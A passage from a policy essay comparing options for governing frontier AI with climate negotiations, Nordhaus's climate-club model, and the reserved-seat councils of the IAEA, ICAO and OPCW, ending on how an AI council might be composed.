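The talks gave other governments no text to accept or reject, so their responses are hard to judge. Putin said in Shenzhen that all three leaders broadly agreed on the need to watch some uses of AI to prevent security threats, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. He took part in the three-way meeting, so his approval doesn't show how governments outside it saw the talks. Four days later, Guterres called in Barbados for a multilateral framework.

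Some governments resisted the new vocabulary, or at least did not see the need for it. The Insider's *Трамп исключил глав МВФ и Всемирного банка из числа участников саммита G20* (2026) reports that in October the Trump administration demanded that the International Monetary Fund replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in a statement by its governing committee, and that the demand puzzled several members.

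Countries outside the talks may have had some indirect influence. Asia Times (2026) reports a claim by Chinese state media and commentators that Washington wanted the September talks because it feared losing ground after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. These sources had an obvious interest in making that claim. But the United States and China both want customers and allies, which gives them a reason to listen to the countries they are courting, and a country that can choose between American and Chinese models can withhold its business from either.

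On 20 November Trump announced that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which shows how limited that influence is. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had planned very large projects with American partners and stood to lose a great deal, but they had no vote on the decision.

As of early December, Trump and Xi planned to meet for the fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that the United States had removed much of the substance from the summit's agenda and was treating the summit as a setting for the two leaders' talks.

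The G20 might have been a compromise between a group of two states and a group of 193. If minerals are left aside, its members include nine of the twelve states on the loose list of capability holders, all but Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. They also include India, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa. The American agenda for the full summit promotes AI innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026). AI regulation is on the agenda for the meeting between Trump and Xi, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026).

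## Climate negotiations: small groups of large emitters against the universal convention

Climate diplomats have argued for more than thirty years about whether every state or only the largest emitters should set the rules. Governments adopted the universal treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, in 1992 to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. They have also negotiated in smaller groups, some within the convention's conferences and others outside them.

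### A universal treaty with a fixed list of duties

The convention had 194 parties by December 2009, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), a record of that year's conference in Copenhagen. The parties meet every year and decide by consensus, although they never adopted consensus as a rule. They could not agree on the voting clause in their draft rules of procedure, so they have applied the rest of the draft since their first conference. At Copenhagen, Papua New Guinea proposed deciding by a two-thirds majority, arguing that agreement at the lowest common denominator was "gravely negligent" given the danger. Eleven days of consultations produced no agreement, and the old practice continued. Ending it also takes consensus, so any state that wants to keep its veto can block the change.

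Although the parties have equal seats, their duties differ under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. Every state must help to protect the climate, and how much it must do depends on how much it contributed to the problem and what it is capable of. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) explains that the principle takes account of both historical and current emissions.

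Governments applied the principle in 1992 by listing, in Annex I of the convention, the industrialized countries and those then moving to a market economy, which accepted heavier duties. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave these countries emissions targets averaging a 5.2% cut below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012, and gave developing countries none. The United States helped to design the protocol but never ratified it.

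The list reflected emissions in 1992, when most came from rich countries. China then produced about a tenth of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. It overtook the United States in about 2006, and by the early 2020s its share was around 30%. According to the International Court of Justice, citing the UN's climate science panel, 42% of all human greenhouse gas emissions since industrialization occurred between 1990 and 2019. Much of the warming therefore comes from emissions released after the list was written.

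The parties can amend the list. At Copenhagen they added Malta, a country of about 400,000 people, which had asked to join because it had already accepted similar duties as a member of the European Union. But a country that was not on the list, such as the largest emitter, had little reason to volunteer, and under consensus the other parties could not outvote it.

By 2009 this had produced a deadlock. Developed countries said new targets would mean little unless the United States and the major developing countries joined the talks. Developing countries wanted the countries on the list to commit to deeper cuts first.

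### Copenhagen in 2009

Around 115 leaders came to Copenhagen in December 2009, hoping to settle what would follow Kyoto's first targets. The main negotiating text ran to nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets marking disagreements. The Danish hosts wanted to offer a shorter compromise, but an early draft leaked to the press, and many developing countries objected that the hosts were replacing a text everyone had worked on. The conference lost a day to consultations about how to proceed. On the night before the final day, negotiators were still arguing about whether to form a smaller group.

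The leaders at Copenhagen formed a small negotiating group anyway. By the American count, about 30 countries took part, including the major economies and representatives of regional groups. Grenada spoke for the small island states and Lesotho for the least developed countries. Barack Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the last points among themselves. Obama then announced the Copenhagen Accord before most delegations had seen it, and many delegates first read about it on the internet.

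The closing session opened at three in the morning and lasted nearly 13 hours. The Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, asked the other delegations to read the text and decide within an hour. Bolivia's delegate took offence at having to decide on the lives of millions of people in that time. Inside Climate News' *Obama’s Copenhagen Pact Unravels* reports that Tuvalu's negotiator, Ian Fry, called Obama's announcement "negotiation by media". Fry also said the text lacked a scientific basis and an international insurance mechanism. Sudan's delegate called the Accord a suicide note for Africa.

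Most of the poorer countries disagreed with these critics. The spokespersons for the small island states, the least developed countries and the African Group all urged the conference to adopt the Accord, and Grenada's delegate defended the process as "sincere and legitimate". All three groups had been represented in the small-group talks that drafted the Accord. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua led the opposition, which also included Tuvalu and Sudan.

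Because the conference decided by consensus, a handful of objectors could block the Accord's adoption. The conference only "took note" of it and let countries register their support and submit their targets by the end of January 2010. Under Papua New Guinea's two-thirds rule, half a dozen opponents among 194 parties could not have stopped it. The Accord was not adopted that night because each party held a veto, and a universal body does not have to give every member one.

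The next conference, in Cancún in December 2010, adopted much of the Accord's content, a year later than its supporters had wanted. Only Bolivia objected, and the Mexican chair ruled that consensus did not give one country a right of veto.

The small group obtained concessions that two years of universal talks had not. Developed countries promised $30 billion for 2010 to 2012 and set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020. According to the post-mortem *The Copenhagen conference*, developing countries agreed for the first time to list their own efforts in an international document and accept some form of international review. But to get these concessions, the leaders gave up binding cuts and let each country choose its own pledge. Many observers considered the result a step back from Kyoto.

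### Paris in 2015 and the case that Vanuatu pursued

The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the system of national pledges and required every party to prepare and submit a national contribution, whether or not it was on the 1992 list. Richer countries are still expected to do more. The United States and China, both large emitters, had made the agreement easier to reach by announcing their own plans together in November 2014.

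Small states changed the temperature goal of the climate negotiations. At Copenhagen, the island states asked for a 1.5°C limit on warming, but the accord mentioned it only as a subject for later review. Before and during the Paris talks, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, assembled a group that became known as the High Ambition Coalition. It included island and African states, the European Union and eventually the United States. The Paris Agreement commits the parties to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In 2025, the International Court of Justice described 1.5°C as the parties' agreed primary temperature goal.

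A better goal achieves less if no country has to meet it. Each government decides how much it will cut emissions, within limits that the Court has since described, and faces no penalty for falling short. The economist William Nordhaus argues in *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) that voluntary arrangements such as Kyoto and Paris encourage countries to free-ride on the efforts of others.

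The islands also failed to secure a basis for liability or compensation in Paris, where the conference stated in its decision that the article on loss and damage provided none. Vanuatu, a Pacific state of some 330,000 people, then pursued the question through the International Court of Justice. Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025), in *ICJ*, trace the case to a group of Pacific island students who won the support of Vanuatu's government. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Court what international law requires of states on climate change and what follows if they breach it.

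The Court answered on 23 July 2025, after more than 250 submissions from states and international organizations, the most in its history. All the judges voted for the opinion, which had happened only four times before in 29 advisory opinions, according to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025*. In the opinion, which is not binding, they concluded that states have a duty under general international law to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not they belong to the climate treaties, and that countries injured by a breach may be entitled to reparation.

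In May 2026 the General Assembly voted on a resolution welcoming the International Court of Justice's opinion on climate change. Vanuatu introduced it for a group that included Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore. The vote was 141 in favour and 8 against, with 28 abstentions, according to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the eight. The American delegate complained that the text treated non-binding conclusions as obligations. Major emitters had already pressed successfully for milder wording, according to The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026).

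Vanuatu could obtain the resolution and the opinion because the Assembly votes by majority and the Court hears any state that wants to make a submission. Under the consensus practice of the climate conferences, one of the eight opponents could have tried to block the text. But the resolution and the opinion do not directly cut emissions. A vulnerable state with a seat can influence the goal and the legal standard, and it still has to wait for others to comply.

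### What small groups have delivered

Many specialists concluded from Copenhagen that the universal convention should not be the only forum. Bodansky (2010), in *The International Climate Change Regime*, argues that the problems were too fundamental to blame on poor chairing, and that states should also act through other forums. The political scientist David Victor went further in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011). He proposed that the countries that matter most bargain in a small club. Each would offer what it would do alone and how much more it would do if others matched it. Other countries could join later by negotiating their own terms.

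In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Robert Keohane and Victor argued that a loose collection of partly connected bodies adapts better than a single comprehensive treaty. They observed that governments had already created many such bodies, covering subjects from trade to development lending. On this view, negotiators do not have to choose the same set of countries for every issue.

The closest thing to Victor's club was the Major Economies Forum on Energy and Climate, which Obama launched in March 2009. Its 17 members, including China, India and the European Union, produced roughly four-fifths of global emissions. In July 2009 its leaders recognized the scientific view that warming should not exceed 2°C, a goal that reappeared in the Copenhagen Accord. They could not agree on a global emissions target for 2050 because the large developing countries would not accept one.

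The Forum began a clean technology partnership that led to the Clean Energy Ministerial, a regular meeting of energy ministers. In September 2021, the United States and the European Union announced the Global Methane Pledge at a meeting of the Forum. The pledge is a voluntary effort to cut methane emissions by at least 30% between 2020 and 2030. More than 100 countries had joined by its formal launch at the universal conference two months later.

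The Forum therefore produced a shared goal and some useful projects, but no binding cuts. China and India held much the same position in talks among 17 parties as in talks among 194, which suggests that the number of negotiators was not the main obstacle to a strong agreement. The Forum also depended on its host, the United States, and lapsed under the first Trump administration. Canada, China and the European Union set up a separate ministerial meeting in 2017.

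### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015) argues in *Climate Clubs* that small groups fail for the same reason as universal treaties, which is that neither punishes countries that stay out. In his model, a self-interested country that produces a share *θ* of world output, and suffers the same share of climate damage, will price its own emissions at only *θ* × *γ*, where *γ* is the damage one more tonne of carbon dioxide does to the world. A country with a tenth of world output therefore counts only a tenth of the harm it does. Averaged over countries of their actual sizes, the resulting price is about 12% of the one that would be best for everyone.

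His proposed club would agree on a minimum carbon price. Members could use a tax or tradable permits to reach it, and would charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club.

To test the idea, Nordhaus built a model of the world economy in 15 regions, using 2011 data. Each region joins or stays out according to its own income, after counting the cost of cutting emissions, the climate damage it avoids and the effects of tariffs. He tried all 44 combinations of four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, and eleven tariff rates, from 0% to 10%. For each combination, a computer started with some set of members and picked regions at random to join or leave. If all the switching regions gained, the change stood. This continued until no group of regions wanted to join or leave, or until the membership began to cycle through the same sets.

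His worked example shows why the tariff matters. It assumes that the price is $25, all the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | +10.7 | +7.3 |
| Net result with no tariff | −1.2 | +7.0 |
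| Effect of a 4% tariff | +36.7 | −15.6 |
| Net result with a 4% tariff | +35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States is $8.2 billion better off outside the group without the tariff, but with the tariff it is $44.1 billion better off inside, partly because members benefit from taxing the countries that stay out.

Across the simulations, no region joined at any carbon price when the tariff was zero. Nordhaus also started the model with the original Kyoto countries as members and no penalties, and the coalition always collapsed. With tariffs, the outcome depended on how much the club asked of its members:

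- At $12.50 or $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 3% was enough to achieve all the possible gains.
- At $50, a tariff of 5% achieved over 90% of them.
- At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, and the club achieved very little at most tariff rates.

The most demanding club fails because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of the tariff to outsiders stays the same. If all regions took part, the four prices would cut emissions by 9%, 18%, 36% and 72%. A small trade penalty can therefore support a moderate rule but not a drastic one.

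These results depend on the generous assumptions that countries outside the club do not retaliate and that governments amend trade law to allow the tariffs. Nordhaus warns that the proposal could endanger the open trading system, and calls it an extended example, not a specific treaty. No government has tried it. The G7 launched a Climate Club in 2022 without penalty tariffs. The European Union began to apply a border charge in 2026, but it depends on the carbon in particular goods, and Nordhaus found that such charges do little to get countries to join.

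He also calculated the price each region would prefer if a tonne caused $25 of global damage. China would prefer $14, the United States $28, India $31 and sub-Saharan Africa $39. A price agreed between the two largest emitters would probably be lower than most of the exposed regions wanted. But including every region might not raise it much, because the average preferred price is $28 weighted by economic size and $27 weighted by population. South Africa, with its coal-heavy economy, would prefer only $9, so regions exposed to the harm do not always support a strict rule.

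### Falkner and Eckersley on small groups

In *A Minilateral Solution for Global Climate Change?* (2016), the political scientist Robert Falkner separates three claims that supporters of small groups tend to treat as one: that small groups make bargaining easier, that they can offer benefits only members enjoy, and that they give the great powers a larger role, which might make the system more acceptable to them. He doubts that smaller numbers alone can remove the conflicts of interest behind the deadlock, but thinks clubs can help the great powers talk and can encourage action if they offer real benefits to members. The record of the Major Economies Forum supports him on both points.

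In *Moving Forward in the Climate Negotiations* (2012), Robyn Eckersley rejects a club of major emitters because it would unfairly exclude the countries that suffer most from its decisions, but she accepts that negotiation among nearly 200 states is too slow. She proposes inclusive minilateralism, in which a small council would represent the most capable, the most responsible and the most vulnerable states. The council would work within the convention, whose parties would still decide whether to adopt its proposals.

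The leaders' group at Copenhagen was a rough version of this, with mixed results. Grenada, Lesotho and the Maldives took part and defended the outcome afterwards, which is good evidence that giving vulnerable states a seat wins support. But nobody had agreed beforehand who could speak for whom, and Tuvalu did not consider itself bound by what Grenada accepted. Such a council would need a settled method for choosing representatives and some protection for states that are outvoted.

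### The United States leaves

The universal convention is now losing the country with the largest historical emissions. The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice, according to the United Nations' formal notice to the other parties, *United States of America* (2025). It had also left under the first Trump administration and returned in 2021.

This time the United States is also leaving the parent treaty. The Trump administration notified the UN on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Until then the United States remains a party, although Scientific American reports that it sent no delegation to the 2025 conference in Brazil. No other country has announced that it would leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the decision.

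By the Court's reasoning, a state outside the treaties keeps its duty to prevent harm and must itself demonstrate that its policies meet that duty. The American government disputes the opinion's authority, so in practice other states can cite this argument but cannot compel compliance. The withdrawal is also a warning against relying on universal membership for its own sake, since the United States left even though consensus had given it a veto for three decades.

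### How far the comparison with frontier AI holds

Governments have a reason to free-ride on both climate and frontier AI, and Nordhaus's formula applies to AI with little change. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if AI damage fell in proportion to output, a self-interested American government would take into account about a quarter of the harm its companies might do worldwide. Holding most of the world's frontier computing power doesn't raise that share.

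The sources of risk are much more concentrated in AI than in climate change. The United States and China emit somewhat over two-fifths of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, but they account for nearly all the computation behind frontier models. At least for now, their governments could therefore do far more about frontier training than about warming.

The same concentration makes universal membership harder to defend on grounds of responsibility. The International Court of Justice described climate change as a risk that all states contribute to, though to very different degrees, and that affects them all. Frontier AI also affects all states, but not all of them contribute to the risk. Tuvalu emits a little carbon dioxide and can be asked to emit less, but it trains no frontier models, so its claim to a say on AI can rest only on its exposure to the risk.

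Eckersley's third group of seats is also hard to fill for AI. Low-lying islands are plainly among the countries most vulnerable to rising seas, but catastrophic AI risks threaten almost every country, so it is unclear which states should speak for the rest. Countries with weak health systems might have the best claim to a seat where the danger is an engineered pandemic.

Carbon dioxide emissions are easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. Governments can estimate them from records of the coal, oil and gas their economies burn, and a tonne does the same harm wherever it comes from. Negotiators can therefore bargain over one number, which Nordhaus considers an important advantage of a carbon price. The nearest equivalent for AI is a limit on training computation, but outsiders often have to estimate how much computation a run used, and two runs of the same size can produce models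 that differ greatly in danger. A club could therefore enforce the limit perfectly and still not control the risk.

Climate negotiators have also had time to recover from mistakes. China overtook the United States in emissions about 14 years after the 1992 list, and Paris replaced the system built on that list nine years later. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate in support of their draft treaty, a model that requires 10²⁶ operations today would require fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ after three years. A list of AI states that took as long to correct would be badly wrong for most of the time it was in force.

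Nordhaus's tariff penalty would transfer poorly to AI. It works because tariffs benefit the members who impose them, whereas the draft treaty's chip ban would cost its members money. Ordinary tariffs could replace or supplement the ban, but in his model they support only rules that cost members little, and a halt to frontier training would cost the leading countries a great deal.

Climate change and AI differ most in the effect of a single defector, because warming depends on total emissions, while loss of control over AI may depend on the least careful developer. If the United States stops cutting emissions, other countries can make up part of the difference. Nordhaus notes that a catastrophic threshold, which he did not model, would change the problem, but even then several combinations of national cuts could keep the world below it. If one company builds a system that nobody can control,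 other countries' restraint cannot make up for it, and a tariff on the country that allowed it would come too late.

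## Seats reserved for technically advanced states: the nuclear, aviation and chemical weapons bodies

Climate negotiators never adopted Eckersley's proposal for a small council inside a universal body, but governments have run roughly similar bodies in other fields for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for international flights, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the ban on those weapons. In each, all member states vote in a large conference, and a smaller group of members makes most of the decisions between conferences. Some seats in the smaller group are reserved for states that meet a technical or industrial test.

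The three bodies differ in who decides which states qualify for the reserved seats. At the nuclear agency the sitting board decides, at the aviation agency all the members do, and in the chemical weapons body each region decides for itself.

### How twelve governments designed the nuclear board

In December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Who should govern the agency was among the most disputed questions in the talks that followed, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history drawn from the agency's archives. The United States wrote a draft statute with seven other states and sent it to 84 governments in August 1955. The next year, twelve governments met in Washington to revise it: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, Belgium, Portugal, South Africa,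 Brazil, India and Czechoslovakia.

The American draft proposed a board of 16, with five seats for the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five for other principal producers and contributors, and six for states elected by the whole membership. Israel commented that no major international organization had "so tortuous a method" of choosing its governing body. Burma feared a monopoly, and Denmark feared a new division of nations into unequal groups. Egypt argued that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. India's delegate warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation" in the atomic age.

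Belgium, which then ruled the Congo and its uranium mines, argued that uranium producers should have seats as a right. Its delegate said there would be no agency without them. Seventy years later, DR Congo's prime minister made a similar argument about cobalt and AI, this time on behalf of the country where the mines are.

The twelve governments settled on a board of 23 seats. Ten would be elected, and the outgoing board would choose who held the other 13. A preparatory commission made those choices the first time.

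| Seats | Test | Holders in 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Most advanced in atomic technology, anywhere | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, France, Canada |
| 5 | Most advanced in a region that has none of those five | Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia, Japan |
| 2 | Uranium producers, taking turns among Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
| 1 | Supplier of technical assistance | Sweden |
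| 10 | Elected by all members, with regard to regional balance | Argentina, Italy, Romania, Egypt, Pakistan, Indonesia, South Korea, Guatemala, Peru, Turkey |

Eleven of the twelve governments that negotiated this formula received reserved seats on the first board. The twelfth, Belgium, was one of the listed uranium producers that would take turns on the board.

When 86 states met in New York in the autumn of 1956 to approve the Statute, the twelve and their allies resisted any change to what members later called a "delicate balance". The Philippines proposed abolishing the three seats for uranium producers and suppliers of assistance, but did not press for a vote. Liberia proposed separate regions for Africa and the Middle East. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for two guaranteed elected seats for the combined region. Both amendments failed, the second on a tied vote, according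 to South Africa's later account.

The conference therefore approved a board on which members chosen by their predecessors outnumbered elected ones by 13 to 10. African governments soon had reason to complain about the elected seats. South Africa's delegate later described a gentlemen's agreement, which not every government accepted, to give Africa and the Middle East one of three elected seats not tied to a region. Morocco, the region's candidate for that seat, lost the 1957 election. In 1961 the members agreed to enlarge the board to give the region more seats, but at the same meeting they again failed to elect an African state.

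### Who counts as "most advanced"

Two amendments, in force since 1963 and 1973, enlarged the elected part of the board, and the second abolished the seats for uranium producers and suppliers of assistance. Under the current IAEA statute, the outgoing board names the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a judgement that includes the production of source materials such as uranium. If any of the statute's eight regions has no member among the ten, the board adds the most advanced member from that region. In practice this gives 13 reserved seats. The General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, elects the other 22 of the board's 35 members.

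Reserved members serve for one year, and the board can name them again without limit. Most elected members serve for two years and then have to stand down for a term. Each of the 35 members has one vote. Decisions need a simple majority, or two-thirds for the budget, so no state has a veto.

Nobody has defined "most advanced", although several governments have tried. In 1969 Belgium argued that the criteria should include installed generating capacity and the ability to make and process nuclear fuel. In 1982 Spain proposed reserving seats for the states with the most nuclear generating capacity, as verified by the agency. It expected 20 states to qualify by 1983 and 23 by 1987.

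In 1988 a working group tried dividing the seats among regions by six different measures: number of member states, population, nuclear power, research capability, uranium production and financial contribution. The group concluded that its analysis showed "the futility of adopting any single factor". An expert group set up in 1995 reached fair agreement on a list of indicators but could not agree on how much weight to give each one. Mayhew reports that nobody has attempted a similar exercise since.

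Without a definition, the seats have followed habit and diplomacy. Brazil held the reserved seat for Latin America in 1957, Argentina held it in 1963, and Brazil held it again in 1973. Each time, the other country held an elected seat. The two were evidently sharing the reserved seat, since their relative skill in atomic technology is unlikely to have reversed twice. Brazil won an elected seat again in September 2026, according to Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026). Australia has held a reserved seat for decades without ever having a nuclear power station, although it mines uranium.

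The board has also set the test aside for political reasons. In 1977 it gave Africa's reserved seat to Egypt because of apartheid, although South Africa had the more advanced nuclear programme. It has not taken away Russia's seat. In June 2026 the European Union called it "unacceptable" that a member holding a reserved seat continued to violate another member's territory (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 8*, 2026). But the EU acknowledged that the designation rested on the Statute and only took note of the decision.

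States with reserved seats have been quick to admit a newcomer whose capability nobody disputed. When China joined the agency in 1984, the board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend one more reserved seat. China took the seat that year, six years before the amendment entered into force. African, Middle Eastern and South Asian states had by then spent seven years asking for more elected seats without getting any.

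Kazakhstan mines about 40% of the world's uranium, more than any other country, but for three decades it could not stand for election to the International Atomic Energy Agency's board because it belonged to none of the agency's regional groups. No group has to accept a new member. The Far East group admitted Kazakhstan only after it announced in 2025 that it would compete with the Philippines for the group's seat.

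### An enlargement that has waited since 1999

Pressure for more elected seats lasted from 1977 until 1 October 1999, when the General Conference approved a board of 43 members, 18 in reserved seats and 25 elected. The amendment is still not in force.

Two-thirds of the members have to accept the amendment, so the number of acceptances required rises as the agency grows. It was 96 in 2007 and 120 by 2025, when 68 members had accepted. The agency had 182 members in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member* (2026), so the amendment then needed 122. Only eight states accepted it between 2017 and 2025. At that pace, the remaining acceptances would take about half a century, even if no new state joined.

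Members also have to approve a list assigning every state to a region, with the support of 90% of those voting. Arab states had insisted on strong safeguards because they did not want Israel in the Middle East group without a peace settlement. Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft existed. Some told him that even having one would be too sensitive, while others said there were several.

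The amendment would also raise the share of reserved seats on the board from 37% to 42%, so it would do less for elected members than its history suggests. Some poorer states may therefore have little reason to hurry, and Iran has called for rethinking the board's structure. But most of the dozen states that still have no region want the amendment in force, because it would guarantee them one.

### The aviation council and its three elections

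Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, ICAO's Assembly, in which all 193 members vote, elects a Council every three years. Article 50(b) requires adequate representation for three groups: states of chief importance in air transport, states that contribute most to facilities for international air navigation, and states whose election ensures that every major region is represented. The Assembly holds a separate election for each group. ICAO's published rules require a secret ballot, and a candidate needs the support of a majority of the states voting.

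In September 2025 the ICAO Assembly elected ten states to the Council for their chief importance in air transport: the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, China, Japan and Australia (ICAO, 2025). It elected another twelve, including India, Nigeria, Singapore and Denmark, for their contribution to air navigation facilities. That left 14 of the Council's 36 seats for geographic representation.

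As at the nuclear agency, the categories have no agreed measurement. The convention does not say how to measure chief importance, so the voters decide what it means. The United Arab Emirates has the world's busiest airport for international passengers, but it took one of the geographic seats in 2025, as did Qatar and South Korea, according to CAPA's *ICAO Assembly elects new ICAO Council member states* (2025). Australia, which has far less international traffic than the Emirates, won a seat as a state of chief importance.

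States win seats in the facilities category for what they do for others. Iceland, with about 400,000 people, won one in 2022. It has few airline passengers by world standards, but it manages air traffic over a large part of the North Atlantic.

### Russia's defeats

Russia had long held a seat as a state of chief importance. In 2022, months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it was one of eleven candidates for eleven places, but most of the voting states did not vote for it, and it lost its seat. FlightGlobal reports that Russia got 80 votes and needed 86, while the other ten candidates won between 147 and 152. The Assembly's president called the result "unprecedented".

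The Assembly then moved the empty place to the geographic election. When too few states win, the rules call for another ballot among the unsuccessful candidates, and Russia would have been the only one. But the Assembly also decides how many states to elect in each category. A state that loses in the first election is automatically a candidate in the second unless it declines. Russia was not a candidate in the second, so it had evidently declined.

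Russia's aviation regulator called the 2022 result "political and temporary". Russia tried again in September 2025 and received 87 votes when it needed 93, according to The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025). Gulf Daily News' *Moscow fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* reports that Russia's representative asked for a repeat round, which the Assembly did not accept. Russia received more votes than in 2022, but more states took part. The majorities required imply about 170 voting states in 2022 and 184 in 2025, so Russia's share was roughly 47% both times.

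Russia is still a member of ICAO and has to meet its standards, but it lost its seat on the Council, which governs the organization and settles disputes. In May 2025 the Council upheld a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands over the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014. Russia rejected the decision. It would probably have done so as a Council member too, but its absence made it easier to say that the Council was an instrument of its opponents.

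The Council is also about to grow from 36 to 40 seats. Members agreed to the increase in October 2016, and it took effect on 12 June 2026, when Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify it, according to CAPA's *ICAO to elect four additional Council member states in Nov-2026* (2026). ICAO called a special Assembly for 19 and 20 November 2026 to elect the four new members. Ratification took nearly ten years, which is slow but still faster than at the nuclear agency.

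### Regional quotas in the chemical weapons council

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. Article VIII creates an Executive Council of 41 members, which the Conference of all member states elects for two years. The Convention gives each region a fixed number of seats and sets some aside, "as a rule", for the states with the most significant chemical industry in that region.

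| Region | Seats | Of which for the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 10 | 5 |
| Asia and Latin America in turn | 1 | None |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

Each region chooses its own candidates, including those for the industrial seats. It must base its choices for the industrial seats on published international data, but also take other regional factors into account.

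A state can hold an industrial seat by ranking near the top of its own region, even if its industry is modest by world standards. South Africa and Brazil, for example, do not have to outrank Germany. This removes the main complaint against the nuclear board, that a worldwide ranking gives rich countries most of the reserved seats. It also gives some reserved seats to states with little of the capability that the rule is supposed to bring in.

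Substantive decisions need the support of two-thirds of the Council's 41 members, so any 14 can block one. A challenge inspection, by contrast, goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state under suspicion may vote. No government has yet requested one, so nobody knows how well this would work.

Under the Scher draft treaty, the United States or China could block an inspection of itself without any other state's support. In the chemical weapons body, a suspected state would need the support of 31 others to block one.

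Russia also failed to win a seat on the Council in November 2023, when four Eastern European states stood for three places and the Conference elected Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania. Russia has one of the region's largest chemical industries, but the words "as a rule" allowed the Conference to leave it out.

### What the choice of judge changes

| | Nuclear board | Aviation council | Chemical weapons council |
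|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 35 | 36, rising to 40 | 41 |
| Reserved for capability or contribution | 13 | 22 in 2025 | 16 |
| Who applies the test | The outgoing board | All members, by secret ballot | Each region, then a vote of all members |
| Agreed measure | None | None | Published industry data, with exceptions |
| Term for reserved members | 1 year, renewable without limit | 3 years, renewable | 2 years, renewable |
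| Russia since 2022 | Kept its seat | Lost its seat | Lost its seat |

Large states with large industries tend to keep their seats regardless of who selects them. Elections to the aviation council have produced little turnover in ordinary times. The ten states that won its top category in 2022 won it again in 2025, and nine of the twelve in the second category were also the same. Similarly, all ten states that the nuclear board treated as technically advanced in 1957 held reserved seats in 1973, although Brazil had given up its place to Argentina for a time.

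The difference shows when most members object to an incumbent. Voters at the aviation and chemical weapons bodies could remove Russia without proving that it had become less capable. On the nuclear board, the members who might have removed Russia depend on the same procedure for their own seats. The board can act, as it did on South Africa in 1977, but that decision has been the exception.

Legitimacy is harder to compare. An elected member can say that most states wanted it there, which a designated member can't. Iran has its own quarrel with the nuclear board, but its description of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" is fair for the reserved seats. But a body that can vote out a state may lose one whose compliance it needs. Removing Russia from the aviation council has done the organization little harm so far, since most of the world's air traffic doesn't cross Russian territory.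 A council on frontier AI couldn't serve its purpose without the United States.

The answer should therefore depend on how many members are indispensable. If a rule would fail without two or three particular states, there is a good case for guaranteeing their seats in the founding text and electing the other members. The case for guaranteeing thirteen seats is much weaker, and I can find no reason in this record for letting the thirteen choose their own successors, beyond its convenience for the first holders.

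### An AI council under each rule

Eleven of the twelve states on the loose list of capability holders would be candidates for reserved seats, because Taiwan could not join a body of states. Seats would be allocated among the eleven differently under each of the three bodies' rules.

Under the nuclear rule, the ten "most advanced" would be ten of those eleven. They would include no state from four of the agency's eight regions: Latin America, Africa, Eastern Europe, and South-East Asia and the Pacific. The board would add the most advanced state in each, perhaps Brazil, South Africa, Poland and Singapore, although each choice would cause a dispute. With 22 elected members, the board would have 36 in total. The eleventh state, possibly Canada or Saudi Arabia, would have to seek an elected seat.

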